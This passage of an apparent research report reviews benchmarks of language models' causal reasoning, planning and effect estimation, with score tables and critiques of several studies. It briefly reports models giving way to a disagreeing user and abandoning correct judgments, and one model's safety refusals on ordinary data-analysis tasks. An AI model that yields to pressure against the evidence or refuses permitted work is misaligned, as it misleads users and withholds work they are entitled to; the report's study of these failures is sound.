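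However, CounterBench's answer key cannot have been pure noise, because Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1% on the benchmark and the open models improved with training. The forest's score is odd, because the same method had done no better than chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which seem to be the questions most similar to CounterBench's.

The higher scores are open to question too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 85.71% can't come from a single run through 1,200 questions, so Wang and colleagues must have used part of the set, left out some answers or averaged several runs. If the random forest's 79.1% is right, the scores of 77% to 86% they report are hardly above what a classifier can score using surface features.

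The claim that models fail to generalise from CLadder therefore rests on numbers that need checking. Publishing the models' full answers would probably settle this quickly. For now, CounterBench does not show whether models generalise from CLadder.

### What kinds of mistake models make

A test that sorts errors by type is more informative than one that gives only a single score. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. The first is about what caused an event, the second about what a new action would lead to, and the third about what would have happened if something had been different. All three questions are about the same passage, so differences in subject or reading difficulty cannot explain a gap in scores between them.

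In one example, a patient with a blocked artery goes untreated for four hours while the damage to his heart gets worse. The third question is whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage, and the passage implies that it would.

| Model | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |

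Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. The newer models score higher at every level, but the gap between the first and last columns has barely changed since GPT-4o.

The wrong options are designed to show why a model fails. One contradicts the passage, another adds an unsupported claim, a third reverses cause and effect, and a fourth is true but irrelevant. When models failed to find a cause, they had usually picked the true but irrelevant option. On questions about interventions and counterfactuals, their wrong answers departed from the passage. A reviewer checking a model's analysis of a hospital report should therefore look for different errors depending on the question, and should check answers about what might have happened against the report line by line.

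The test itself may explain some of the decline. The correct answers to the first question come from existing annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for the other two and human annotators edited them. Questions about hypothetical events also leave more room for disagreement about the correct answer. And finding a cause in a passage often requires only reading comprehension, since the passage may state it outright.

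There is reason to think, though, that the counterfactual gap is real and that many tests understate it. Answering a counterfactual question properly takes three steps. In the coin bet, one first infers from the lost bet that the coin landed tails, then changes the call, and then works out the result. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Executable Counterfactuals* that most tests let models skip the first step, which turns the question into one about an intervention. Their counterfactual problems, written in code and mathematics, require all three steps. Accuracy was 25–40% lower on these than on interventional problems, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

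### Rejecting claims for the right reason

A model that is good at spotting bad causal claims may just be rejecting every causal claim. Always answering "it does not follow", for example, earns a high score on Corr2Cause. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by including both valid and invalid claims among its 5,147 cases. The valid claims ("Sheep") rest on sound designs such as randomised trials and lotteries, while the invalid ones ("Wolves") contain flaws such as confounding, reverse causation and survivorship bias. The benchmark scores acceptance of valid claims and rejection of invalid ones separately, so a model cannot do well on both by always saying no.

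In the middle tier of the benchmark, the evidence is insufficient, and a model has to identify what is missing. Answering "More research is needed" earns no credit. For the hospital's raw figures, a good answer would be that doctors may have treated sicker patients first, so the claim can't be endorsed without knowing how ill each patient was before treatment.

Geng and colleagues also present some cases twice, once neutrally and once with a user who disagrees, and count how often the model switches from a correct judgment to a wrong one. They report that models give way under this pressure. They also found that some models identified a flaw in an argument but still endorsed its conclusion. A person checking the model's work who skims the explanation and sees the word "confounding" may assume that the model has allowed for it.

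Long answers can hide similar gaps. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. A second model breaks each answer down into causal links and checks whether the text makes each one. It also grades the answer against a list of points it should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

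The score doesn't mean that a third of GPT-5.5's reasoning was wrong, because the grading model was told to reject any link that the answer left implicit, and it judged whether an answer was coherent, not whether it was true. Still, its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders, and using a different grading model left the ranking unchanged. The pattern of errors is more useful than the score. In all six models' weaker answers, the most common fault was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. GPT-5.5 kept to the premise better than the others, drifting back towards real-world assumptions in 14.5% of its weaker answers, compared with 30% to 39% for the rest.

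### How people do on the same problems

People make causal errors too, even on problems simple enough to have an agreed right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared people with four language models on collider problems, in which two independent causes share one effect. The people and models judged how likely one variable was, given information about the others.

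The correct answers follow the same pattern as in the small ward, where a broken leg makes pneumonia less likely only among inpatients. People tend to assume that if one cause is present, the other probably is too, even when they know nothing about the effect. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude, came closer to the correct probabilities than the people did.

These were short problems with the causal graph stated in advance, and the participants were not statisticians. The result is weak evidence about who would do better with messy hospital records, where the difficult part is deciding what the graph should be. But it does mean that human answers are a poor standard for judging whether a model reasons correctly, and that a reviewer without training in causal inference may introduce mistakes the model had avoided.

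### What would separate reasoning from shortcuts

A better test would keep the numbers the same and change the causal story. The hospital's table would work because its numbers imply that the treatment helps if staff recorded severity before treatment began, but harms if they recorded it later, after the treatment had made many patients worse. Both versions would also need to include the assumption that there are no other confounders.

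A model should get credit only if it answers both versions correctly. Any rule that uses only the percentages gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while random guessing scores 25%. The test would need many such pairs, with varied wording, so that models could not just learn that "before" means yes and "later" means no. It would also need a third version that omits when staff recorded severity, where the correct answer is that the figures are not enough to decide. This would fix a flaw in the deletion experiments, where CLadder's format did not let models give that answer.

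Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping question generators private. Failing that, they want researchers to train a simple model on the public questions and report its score as a baseline. Researchers could also publish every model's answer to every question. They could then measure directly how language models do on the questions the simple model gets wrong, instead of working out a lower bound from the totals as above.

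*Better Think Thrice* proposes another test, which checks whether a model's answers remain consistent with one another under hypothetical interventions. For instance, if a model answers that treating everyone would raise recovery from 60% to 70%, it should not also answer that withdrawing the treatment from everyone would leave recovery at 70%. When answers are inconsistent, a reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right one, though a model can pass this test and still be wrong.

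## How reliably do language models follow formal rules?

By early 2026, the best language models could write valid plans of more than 200 steps without outside tools. Two years earlier, models struggled with the simplest planning tasks. But they are still not dependable. The strongest model in a large planning test failed about a third of the tasks, and rewording alone still makes models fail some problems they can otherwise solve. This matters for causal analysis because once an analyst has settled on a causal graph, much of the remaining work is following formal rules.

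### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately therefore uses the same number of layers whether the problem takes three steps or three hundred.

Some tasks seem to require working one step at a time, such as following a ball hidden under one of five cups as someone swaps the cups in pairs. Theorists have shown that, if a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, a transformer that answers immediately cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists of swaps.

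A model that writes out its reasoning can note the ball's position after each swap. Everything it writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so the text works as a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The answer depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length n:

| Steps written | What a transformer can do |
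|---|---|
| None | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, however long the input |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Follow any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Tell whether a directed path connects two points in a graph |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

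The fourth row is directly relevant to causal graphs, where checking whether a variable is an effect of the treatment means following arrows from the treatment through any variables in between. A model might be able to do this on a small graph without writing out any steps, but on a large enough graph it has to write out its search.

The general result is a pair of bounds. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

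TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

A transformer that writes out t intermediate steps can simulate at least t steps of a Turing machine, but not vastly more. With no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field.

These results show what some transformer could do with ideal settings, not that training would ever find those settings. The constructions also assume slight changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier text. The theory does remove one reason for pessimism, that transformers might be unable in principle to carry out long derivations. Experiments are needed to measure how often a trained model makes mistakes along the way.

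### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a derivation right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects one, the chance of a flawless 100-step derivation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step therefore makes little difference on short problems, but it can turn near-certain failure on a long one into a reasonable chance of success.

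Both assumptions can be wrong. If a model with a 1% error rate per step corrects 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) makes this objection, arguing that the calculation treats failure as inevitable only because it assumes that models can't recognise their limitations and adapt.

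A model that misreads a rule will get every step that uses the rule wrong, so its errors are not independent. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer reduces random errors, but does not correct a misreading that recurs in every run.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail at long derivations is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The researchers tested models on four puzzles that can be made gradually harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

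Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to fall at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, almost always solved the five-disk version but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In that puzzle, three actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with a rival's agent unless their own agent is there. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more.

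Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out, but their performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The same thing happened with a checker-jumping puzzle.

Critics soon found flaws in the Apple team's study. In a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, yet the team had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. He also calculated that a list of moves for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit within the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens (words and word fragments). When he instead asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

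Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping river crossings with six or more pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argue that the main finding stands because the models failed well before either problem could arise. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. To check whether long answers failed because they gave the model more chances to pick a wrong word at random, they also switched off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's word choice, and its accuracy still collapsed.

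Their argument is stronger on this point. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well short of the output limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length. That could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move a sixth of the way through. His program test shows that the models could reproduce a procedure found in many textbooks, which is different from executing it. In practice, though, an agent that can write and run the program does not need to execute the procedure itself.

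In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Simple error compounding does not explain this, because if each move carried the same risk, the number of disks would not affect how far the model got. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity plays a part, since large river-crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web.

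The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a known procedure for a hundred or two hundred moves. Shojaee and colleagues went further and suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers". Planning tests have since given reason to doubt this claim about future models.

### Plans of hundreds of steps

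A planning task specifies the objects, what each action requires and changes, the starting state and the goal. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Because the rules are formal, a program can check every step of a proposed plan.

PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tasks, long served as evidence that language models cannot plan. Its tasks are small by the standards of the field. The block-stacking tasks involve at most five blocks and have solutions of at most 16 steps. Recent models' scores vary a good deal. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate over four PlanBench datasets of 97% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash unaided, and 77% for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini. The larger GPT-5.4 also did much worse unaided than with a system that helps models plan.

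Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks of eight types, including some with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a validation program checked each plan. For comparison, they also ran winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are conventional programs that search for plans, and they had half an hour per task.

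| Type of task (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu, best conventional planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
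| All 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Several of the newer models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for Miconic, which involves operating lifts. To have an even chance of completing that many steps correctly, a model can make only about one uncorrected error per 2,500 steps on average. A single success does not show that GPT-5 is normally that accurate, but models that usually go wrong around move 40 would hardly ever produce such a plan.

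The last column shows the results when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test whether the model relies on the meaning of words. This change makes no difference to a conventional planner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the task types from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But it never recognised the other four types, and it still solved 134 of those tasks, compared with 141 under the original names. This is good evidence of symbolic reasoning in the sense used here, since the random strings contained no information about what to do.

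The models' success depended more on the kind of planning a task required than on the length of the plan. They did best where a plan repeats the same few actions, as in Spanner, where both models solved every task. They did worst on Rovers and Sokoban. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to look ahead and compare alternatives. Finding the shortest possible plan takes even more search, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage there.

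Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) also reported in *SATBench* that models were weak at search. Its 2,100 puzzles come from logical formulas, each a list of constraints on yes-or-no variables, and the model must decide whether any combination of values satisfies them all. A language model turned each formula into a story, and an automatic solver helped check that the story still matched the formula. Wei and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that the models of the time had fundamental limitations in this kind of reasoning. Planning also involves search, so Gemini's planning results suggest that "fundamental" was too strong, but its scores on Sokoban and Rovers show that the weakness remains.

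Conventional planners are built to return only valid plans, but a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid. Corrêa and colleagues had to run the validation program to tell valid plans from invalid ones. Language models also use far more computing power than conventional planners.

### When an irrelevant detail changes the answer

A person who can follow a rule should still be able to follow it when a problem changes in ways that don't affect the rule. Several experiments have tested whether language models can do this on easy problems, where neither length nor search makes the task difficult.

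The best-known study is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. But GPT-4o scored 95% on both. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov later argued that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under the alternative test.

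Another experiment gave a clearer result by adding to each problem a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on problems with such remarks. Showing some of the models eight worked examples of the same question without the remark did not restore their accuracy.

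Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The error does look like a habit from school exercises, in which every number usually has a purpose. But some of the remarks, such as a plan to donate part of a purchase in a question about its cost, might also mislead a person. Real records contain many irrelevant facts, so the weakness would matter in practice if it persisted. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

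*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested models with misleading symbols. Each model received a table that assigns a word to every digit and operator, followed by a sum written in those words. In one sum, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stands for 34825 + 6071 =. The correct answer is 40896, but a model misled by the wording answers "Paris". Other versions of the test used nonsense strings, unrelated words or ordinary statements for the same sums.

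With nonsense strings, all four models were right at least 94% of the time. With questions that invite a one-word answer, OpenAI's o1 was right 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 88%, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 only 40%. GPT-4o usually got the sum wrong, but it always attempted it rather than answering the hidden question, so a reader could not tell from the form of its answer that the words had interfered.

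De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine capacity for reasoning, but this fits poorly with their finding that o1 was right every time at every level except the most misleading one. They also suggest that writing out reasoning may make things worse, because only the two reasoning models ever answered the hidden question. But among OpenAI's models, the reasoning model was far more accurate. The experiment shows that misleading words can disrupt simple arithmetic, but it used only five different sums and four models from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now.

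In the more recent *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in small block-stacking tasks. The language model they used produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the ordinary terms and 40.0% when all the terms were unfamiliar. This model is plainly weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are little evidence of how the best models perform. It never declined to answer, but it proposed more malformed or impossible actions as more terms were renamed.

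They also found that a decades-old formula from planning research predicts very well how long the shortest solution to a task will be. However, the formula is an incomplete guide to which tasks to give a model. It could not have predicted this drop, because renaming does not change the length of the shortest solution.

### How often a model fails an easy variant

The experiments above allow a rough answer. If a model solves 95% of a set of problems and 63% of their variants, it must fail the variant of at least a third of the problems it solves. The last column of the table gives this minimum for six cases.

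| Change to the problem | Model | Solved before | Solved after | Minimum share of solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark added | GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 34% |
| Irrelevant remark added | o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 17% |
| Misleading words in place of nonsense | GPT-4o | 94% | 40% | 57% |
| Misleading words in place of nonsense | o1 | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| Names scrambled in planning tasks | GPT-5 | 57% | 42% | 26% |
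| Names scrambled in planning tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% | 6% |

The stronger model in each pair lost less, although DeepSeek's reasoning model lost more than its ordinary one. Part of each loss may be due to chance, since a model given the same problem twice may solve it only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro even solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than without. The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. They suggest that the loss can shrink to a few percent, but they do not show it reaching zero.

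### Which formal tasks a model can do alone

The best recent models are close to reliable on derivations of up to about 16 steps with clearly stated rules. Accuracy of around 97%, like Gemini 3 Flash's, is realistic for these problems. The models can also carry out hundreds of steps when the work is repetitive. When a problem requires search, even a strong model may fail more than half the time. These figures come from models of early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may well do better.

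All these tests also state the rules, whereas the ARC-AGI puzzles require a solver to infer each rule from a few examples. De Leeuw and colleagues note that scores on the second version were very low until reasoning models arrived. Scores rose again in late 2025 with agents that write and run code, which led to a third version. Part of that progress came from the software around the model, so a score on these puzzles reflects the whole system, and the same model can score higher or lower with different software.

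The formal part of most causal questions in this report is short. The hospital's adjusted recovery rate, for instance, took two multiplications and an addition. A strong model will seldom get that wrong, and a mistaken graph is the greater danger. But a hospital that relied on 1,000 such analyses a year at 97% accuracy would still act on about 30 wrong ones, with nothing in the answers to show which they were. An ordinary program can check the arithmetic and the paths in the graph, so human reviewers can focus on whether the graph is right.

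## Can AI agents estimate causal effects from data?

The best agents of 2026 can usually estimate a causal effect with fairly small error from a description and a table of data. They are worse at recognising when the data cannot answer the question, and they tend to understate the uncertainty of their estimates. On simulated data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now usually recognises unanswerable questions, but it still tends to understate its uncertainty. On real studies, where nobody supplies the causal graph, models also often adjust for the wrong variables.

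An analysis can go wrong at any of these steps:

| Step | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Define the effect | The difference in recovery rate between treating everyone and treating no one |
| Judge whether it is identified | Yes, if severity is the only confounder and staff recorded it before treatment |
| Choose variables and a method | Adjust for severity, but not for fever |
| Estimate | 70% − 60% = 10 points |
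| State the uncertainty | A 95% interval from about 4 to 16 points |
| Abstain | The right response if nobody had recorded severity |

### Simulated cases with known answers

CausalDS, a benchmark by Leban and colleagues, can test all of these steps because its designers know the true effect in every simulated case. The results here come from the October 2026 version, while press accounts describe a July version.

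Leban and colleagues deliberately make the data tables imperfect. In the harder cases, they replace important variables, such as the treatment or a confounder, with several noisy measurements each. For example, a hospital's table might contain pulse, temperature and a nurse's rating instead of severity. The true values appear in only a small share of the rows, as few as 4%, and the agent has to use those rows to work out how the measurements relate to the missing variable. These changes make an effect harder to estimate but never change whether it is identified.

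Twelve models took each of two exams three times and could not run their own experiments. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, and its mix of tasks is based partly on published studies. The hard exam has 200 tasks, most of them about effects in badly measured data.

In seventeen tasks on the realistic exam, the models had to give the causal graph that a story describes. They got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by Claude Fable 5.1.

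### The irrigation example

One case is about farmland in a dry region. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers' decisions also depend on how easily water passes through the subsoil. Permeable subsoil reduces erosion directly because less water runs off the surface, but nobody has measured it. The graph has four arrows:

subsidy → irrigation, permeability → irrigation, irrigation → erosion, permeability → erosion

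The task is to list the recorded variables that an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. If no adjustment identifies the effect but another method does, the agent should answer "no_backdoor". If no method identifies it, the agent should answer "non_id".

Adjustment cannot work, because permeability is a confounder that nobody measured. The tempting alternative is to use the subsidy as an instrument, which is a variable that affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. But the right answer is "non_id", and some invented numbers show why. According to the story, farmers irrigate a field only if the subsidy is high enough and the subsoil is permeable. Suppose half the fields have permeable subsoil, half of each type receive a high subsidy at random, and erosion in tons per hectare is as follows:

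| | Permeable subsoil | Impermeable subsoil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low subsidy | 2 (not irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) | 4 |
| High subsidy | 5 (irrigated) | 6 (not irrigated) | 5.5 |

The analyst cannot see which fields are permeable, only that a high subsidy raises average erosion by 1.5 tons and leads farmers to irrigate half the fields. Dividing 1.5 by 0.5 gives 3 tons, the correct effect for permeable fields. However, farmers never irrigate impermeable fields, so the data don't show what irrigation would do there. The average effect over all fields would be 1.5 tons if irrigation added no erosion on impermeable fields, and 6 tons if it added 9.

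An economist might report 3 tons by assuming that irrigation has the same effect everywhere, or by limiting the claim to fields that respond to the subsidy. Either could be reasonable if stated openly. But CausalDS requires the average over all fields and allows no assumptions beyond the graph, so a model that relies on the instrument fails.

Most models usually failed to recognize when a causal effect could not be identified from the data. The realistic exam had three questions whose correct answer was that the effect is not identified, and each model made nine attempts in total. GPT-6 Astra got all nine right, GPT-5.5 got seven, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.3 got one each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got none.

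### Knowing when not to answer

The same weakness appears across the exam. The table separates questions that the data can answer from those where a model abstained or should have. It covers tasks with a single right answer, such as yes/no or the sign of an effect.

| Model | Realistic exam: answerable questions right | Realistic exam: abstention right | Hard exam: answerable questions right | Hard exam: abstention right |
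|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.8% | 77.9% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 60.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 86.1% | 48.6% |

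On the realistic exam, several models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Only 16 tasks called for abstention, so the abstention rates are rough. Refusals also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's scores on this exam. Across both kinds of question, GPT-6 Astra had the best result on each exam, passing 96.1% of tasks on the realistic one and 90.4% on the hard one.

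Newer models aren't always better at this. GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.5, but Kimi K3 was right about abstention less often than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 54.6% on the realistic exam and 74.2% on the hard one.

Across both exams, Leban and colleagues counted 796 cases in which a model wrongly treated an effect as identified, and 745 of them involved an instrument or something resembling one. The hard exam has one other structure in which the average effect is never identified, and there ten of the twelve models correctly abstained more than 92% of the time. Models can therefore abstain, but many apply a textbook method when they see an instrument. Some of these failures may reflect the benchmark's strict rule about assumptions. The mistake would still matter to a government deciding whether to irrigate every field, because the estimate would hold only for some of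 them.

Models also make the opposite error, refusing to answer when the data are sufficient. This happens mainly with front-door graphs. Suppose the hospital's doctors choose whom to treat on the basis of an unrecorded impression that also predicts recovery. Adjustment is impossible. But if the treatment works only by lowering fever, and the impression has no other link to fever, the effect is still identified:

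P(R = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σ_f P(F = f | T = t) × Σ_t′ P(R = 1 | F = f, T = t′) × P(T = t′)

The first factor is the effect of treatment on fever, which nothing confounds. The rest is the effect of fever on recovery, adjusted for treatment. Agents that got this wrong noticed the hidden common cause and stopped. Pass rates on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks averaged 41% and ranged from 87% for GPT-6 Astra to 4% for Gemma 4 26B, a small open model.

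Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore be a poor remedy. It might prevent some unsupported claims about instruments, but it would probably also cause more refusals on front-door problems. The model has to work out what each graph allows.

These errors often show up early. Leban and colleagues examined what eight leading models wrote while they worked. In 61% of wrong yes/no, sign or abstention answers, the mistake was already in the first plan the model stated. A reviewer who read only the plan could catch many of these errors before the agent estimated anything.

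### Estimates that are close but too certain

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. On both exams, the models' intervals captured it less often than that. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred in the right place but too narrow.

CausalDS scores an interval from l to u, when the true effect is τ, as

score = (u − l) + 40 × (distance from τ to the interval)

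The distance is zero if the interval contains τ, and lower scores are better. Suppose irrigation really adds 3 tons of erosion. An interval from 2 to 4 scores 2. An interval from 3.2 to 3.6 is narrower and its midpoint is off by only 0.4, but it misses the true value by 0.2, so it scores 0.4 + 40 × 0.2 = 8.4. A decision-maker who trusted the narrower interval would rule out the true value.

GPT-6 Astra comes only fourth on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, because its intervals were poor and a few bad misses weigh heavily in the overall score. Its point estimates were good. A measure that uses only each model's rank in each category puts Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.1, so its fourth place depends partly on how heavily large misses are penalised. Intervals were a weak point for every model.

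Poor measurement made the estimates worse but had little effect on abstention. On the hard exam, the median numerical error was five to fifteen times as large under the most severe noise as under the mildest. The pass rate on questions with a single right answer changed by less than 20 points, in no consistent direction.

On one task in the realistic exam, an agent can calculate correctly and still give a badly wrong interval. Nearly everyone with a low value of the confounder received the treatment, and almost no one with a high value did. The adjustment formula needs treated and untreated cases at every level of the confounder, so an agent has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on how it extrapolates. The true effect was 0.42. Linear or quadratic adjustment gave between 0.34 and 0.41, a more flexible curve gave 0.11, and reconstructing the confounder from its noisy measurements gave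 0.20 or 0.82.

Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. A standard interval around any one of these estimates accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that the method is wrong. In a case like this, the spread between methods is a better guide to the uncertainty than any single method's interval.

Repeating an analysis catches technical faults more reliably than numerical or reasoning errors. When a model failed a task at least once because of a numerical error, it failed all three times in 52% of cases. This happened in 36% of cases for reasoning errors, such as a wrong judgment about identification, and 8% for crashes and other technical faults. Agreement among three runs is therefore weak evidence that an estimate or its interval is right.

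### When the label outweighs the data

An estimate is also worthless if the model ignores the data. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, created data on a drink's effect on health. They made the drink beneficial in one version and harmful in another, and labelled it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which had no effect on health.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was good for people and UltraSugar was bad, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four cases. Each model was right half the time, as one would expect if it had ignored the data. In the full CausalPitfalls benchmark, models did considerably better when they wrote and ran code than when they answered directly from the raw data.

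These are old models, and the drink test is only an illustration with four cases. In a possible sign of improvement, results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the story and variable names but kept the hidden causal model the same. That is an easier test, though, because the names don't suggest an answer that conflicts with the data. An agent analysing a real drug will know the drug's reputation, so the drink test is worth repeating with current models.

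### Choosing a design for real studies

In real research, an analyst often has to find a situation that makes an effect identifiable. Besides adjustment and instruments, two designs are common. Difference-in-differences compares how an outcome changed over time in a treated group with how it changed in an untreated one. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election.

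*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 on 174 questions from published political science papers and textbooks, with the original data. The model could run code, and the paper compared its design and estimate with reference answers. An answer was "fully specified" if the design, the variables and the type of effect all matched the reference.

| Design | Right design | Fully specified | Median error of estimate |
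|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences (67 questions) | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Instrument (22 questions) | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables (40 questions) | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Regression discontinuity (44 questions) | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| All 174, including one randomised trial | 81% | 38% | 14% |

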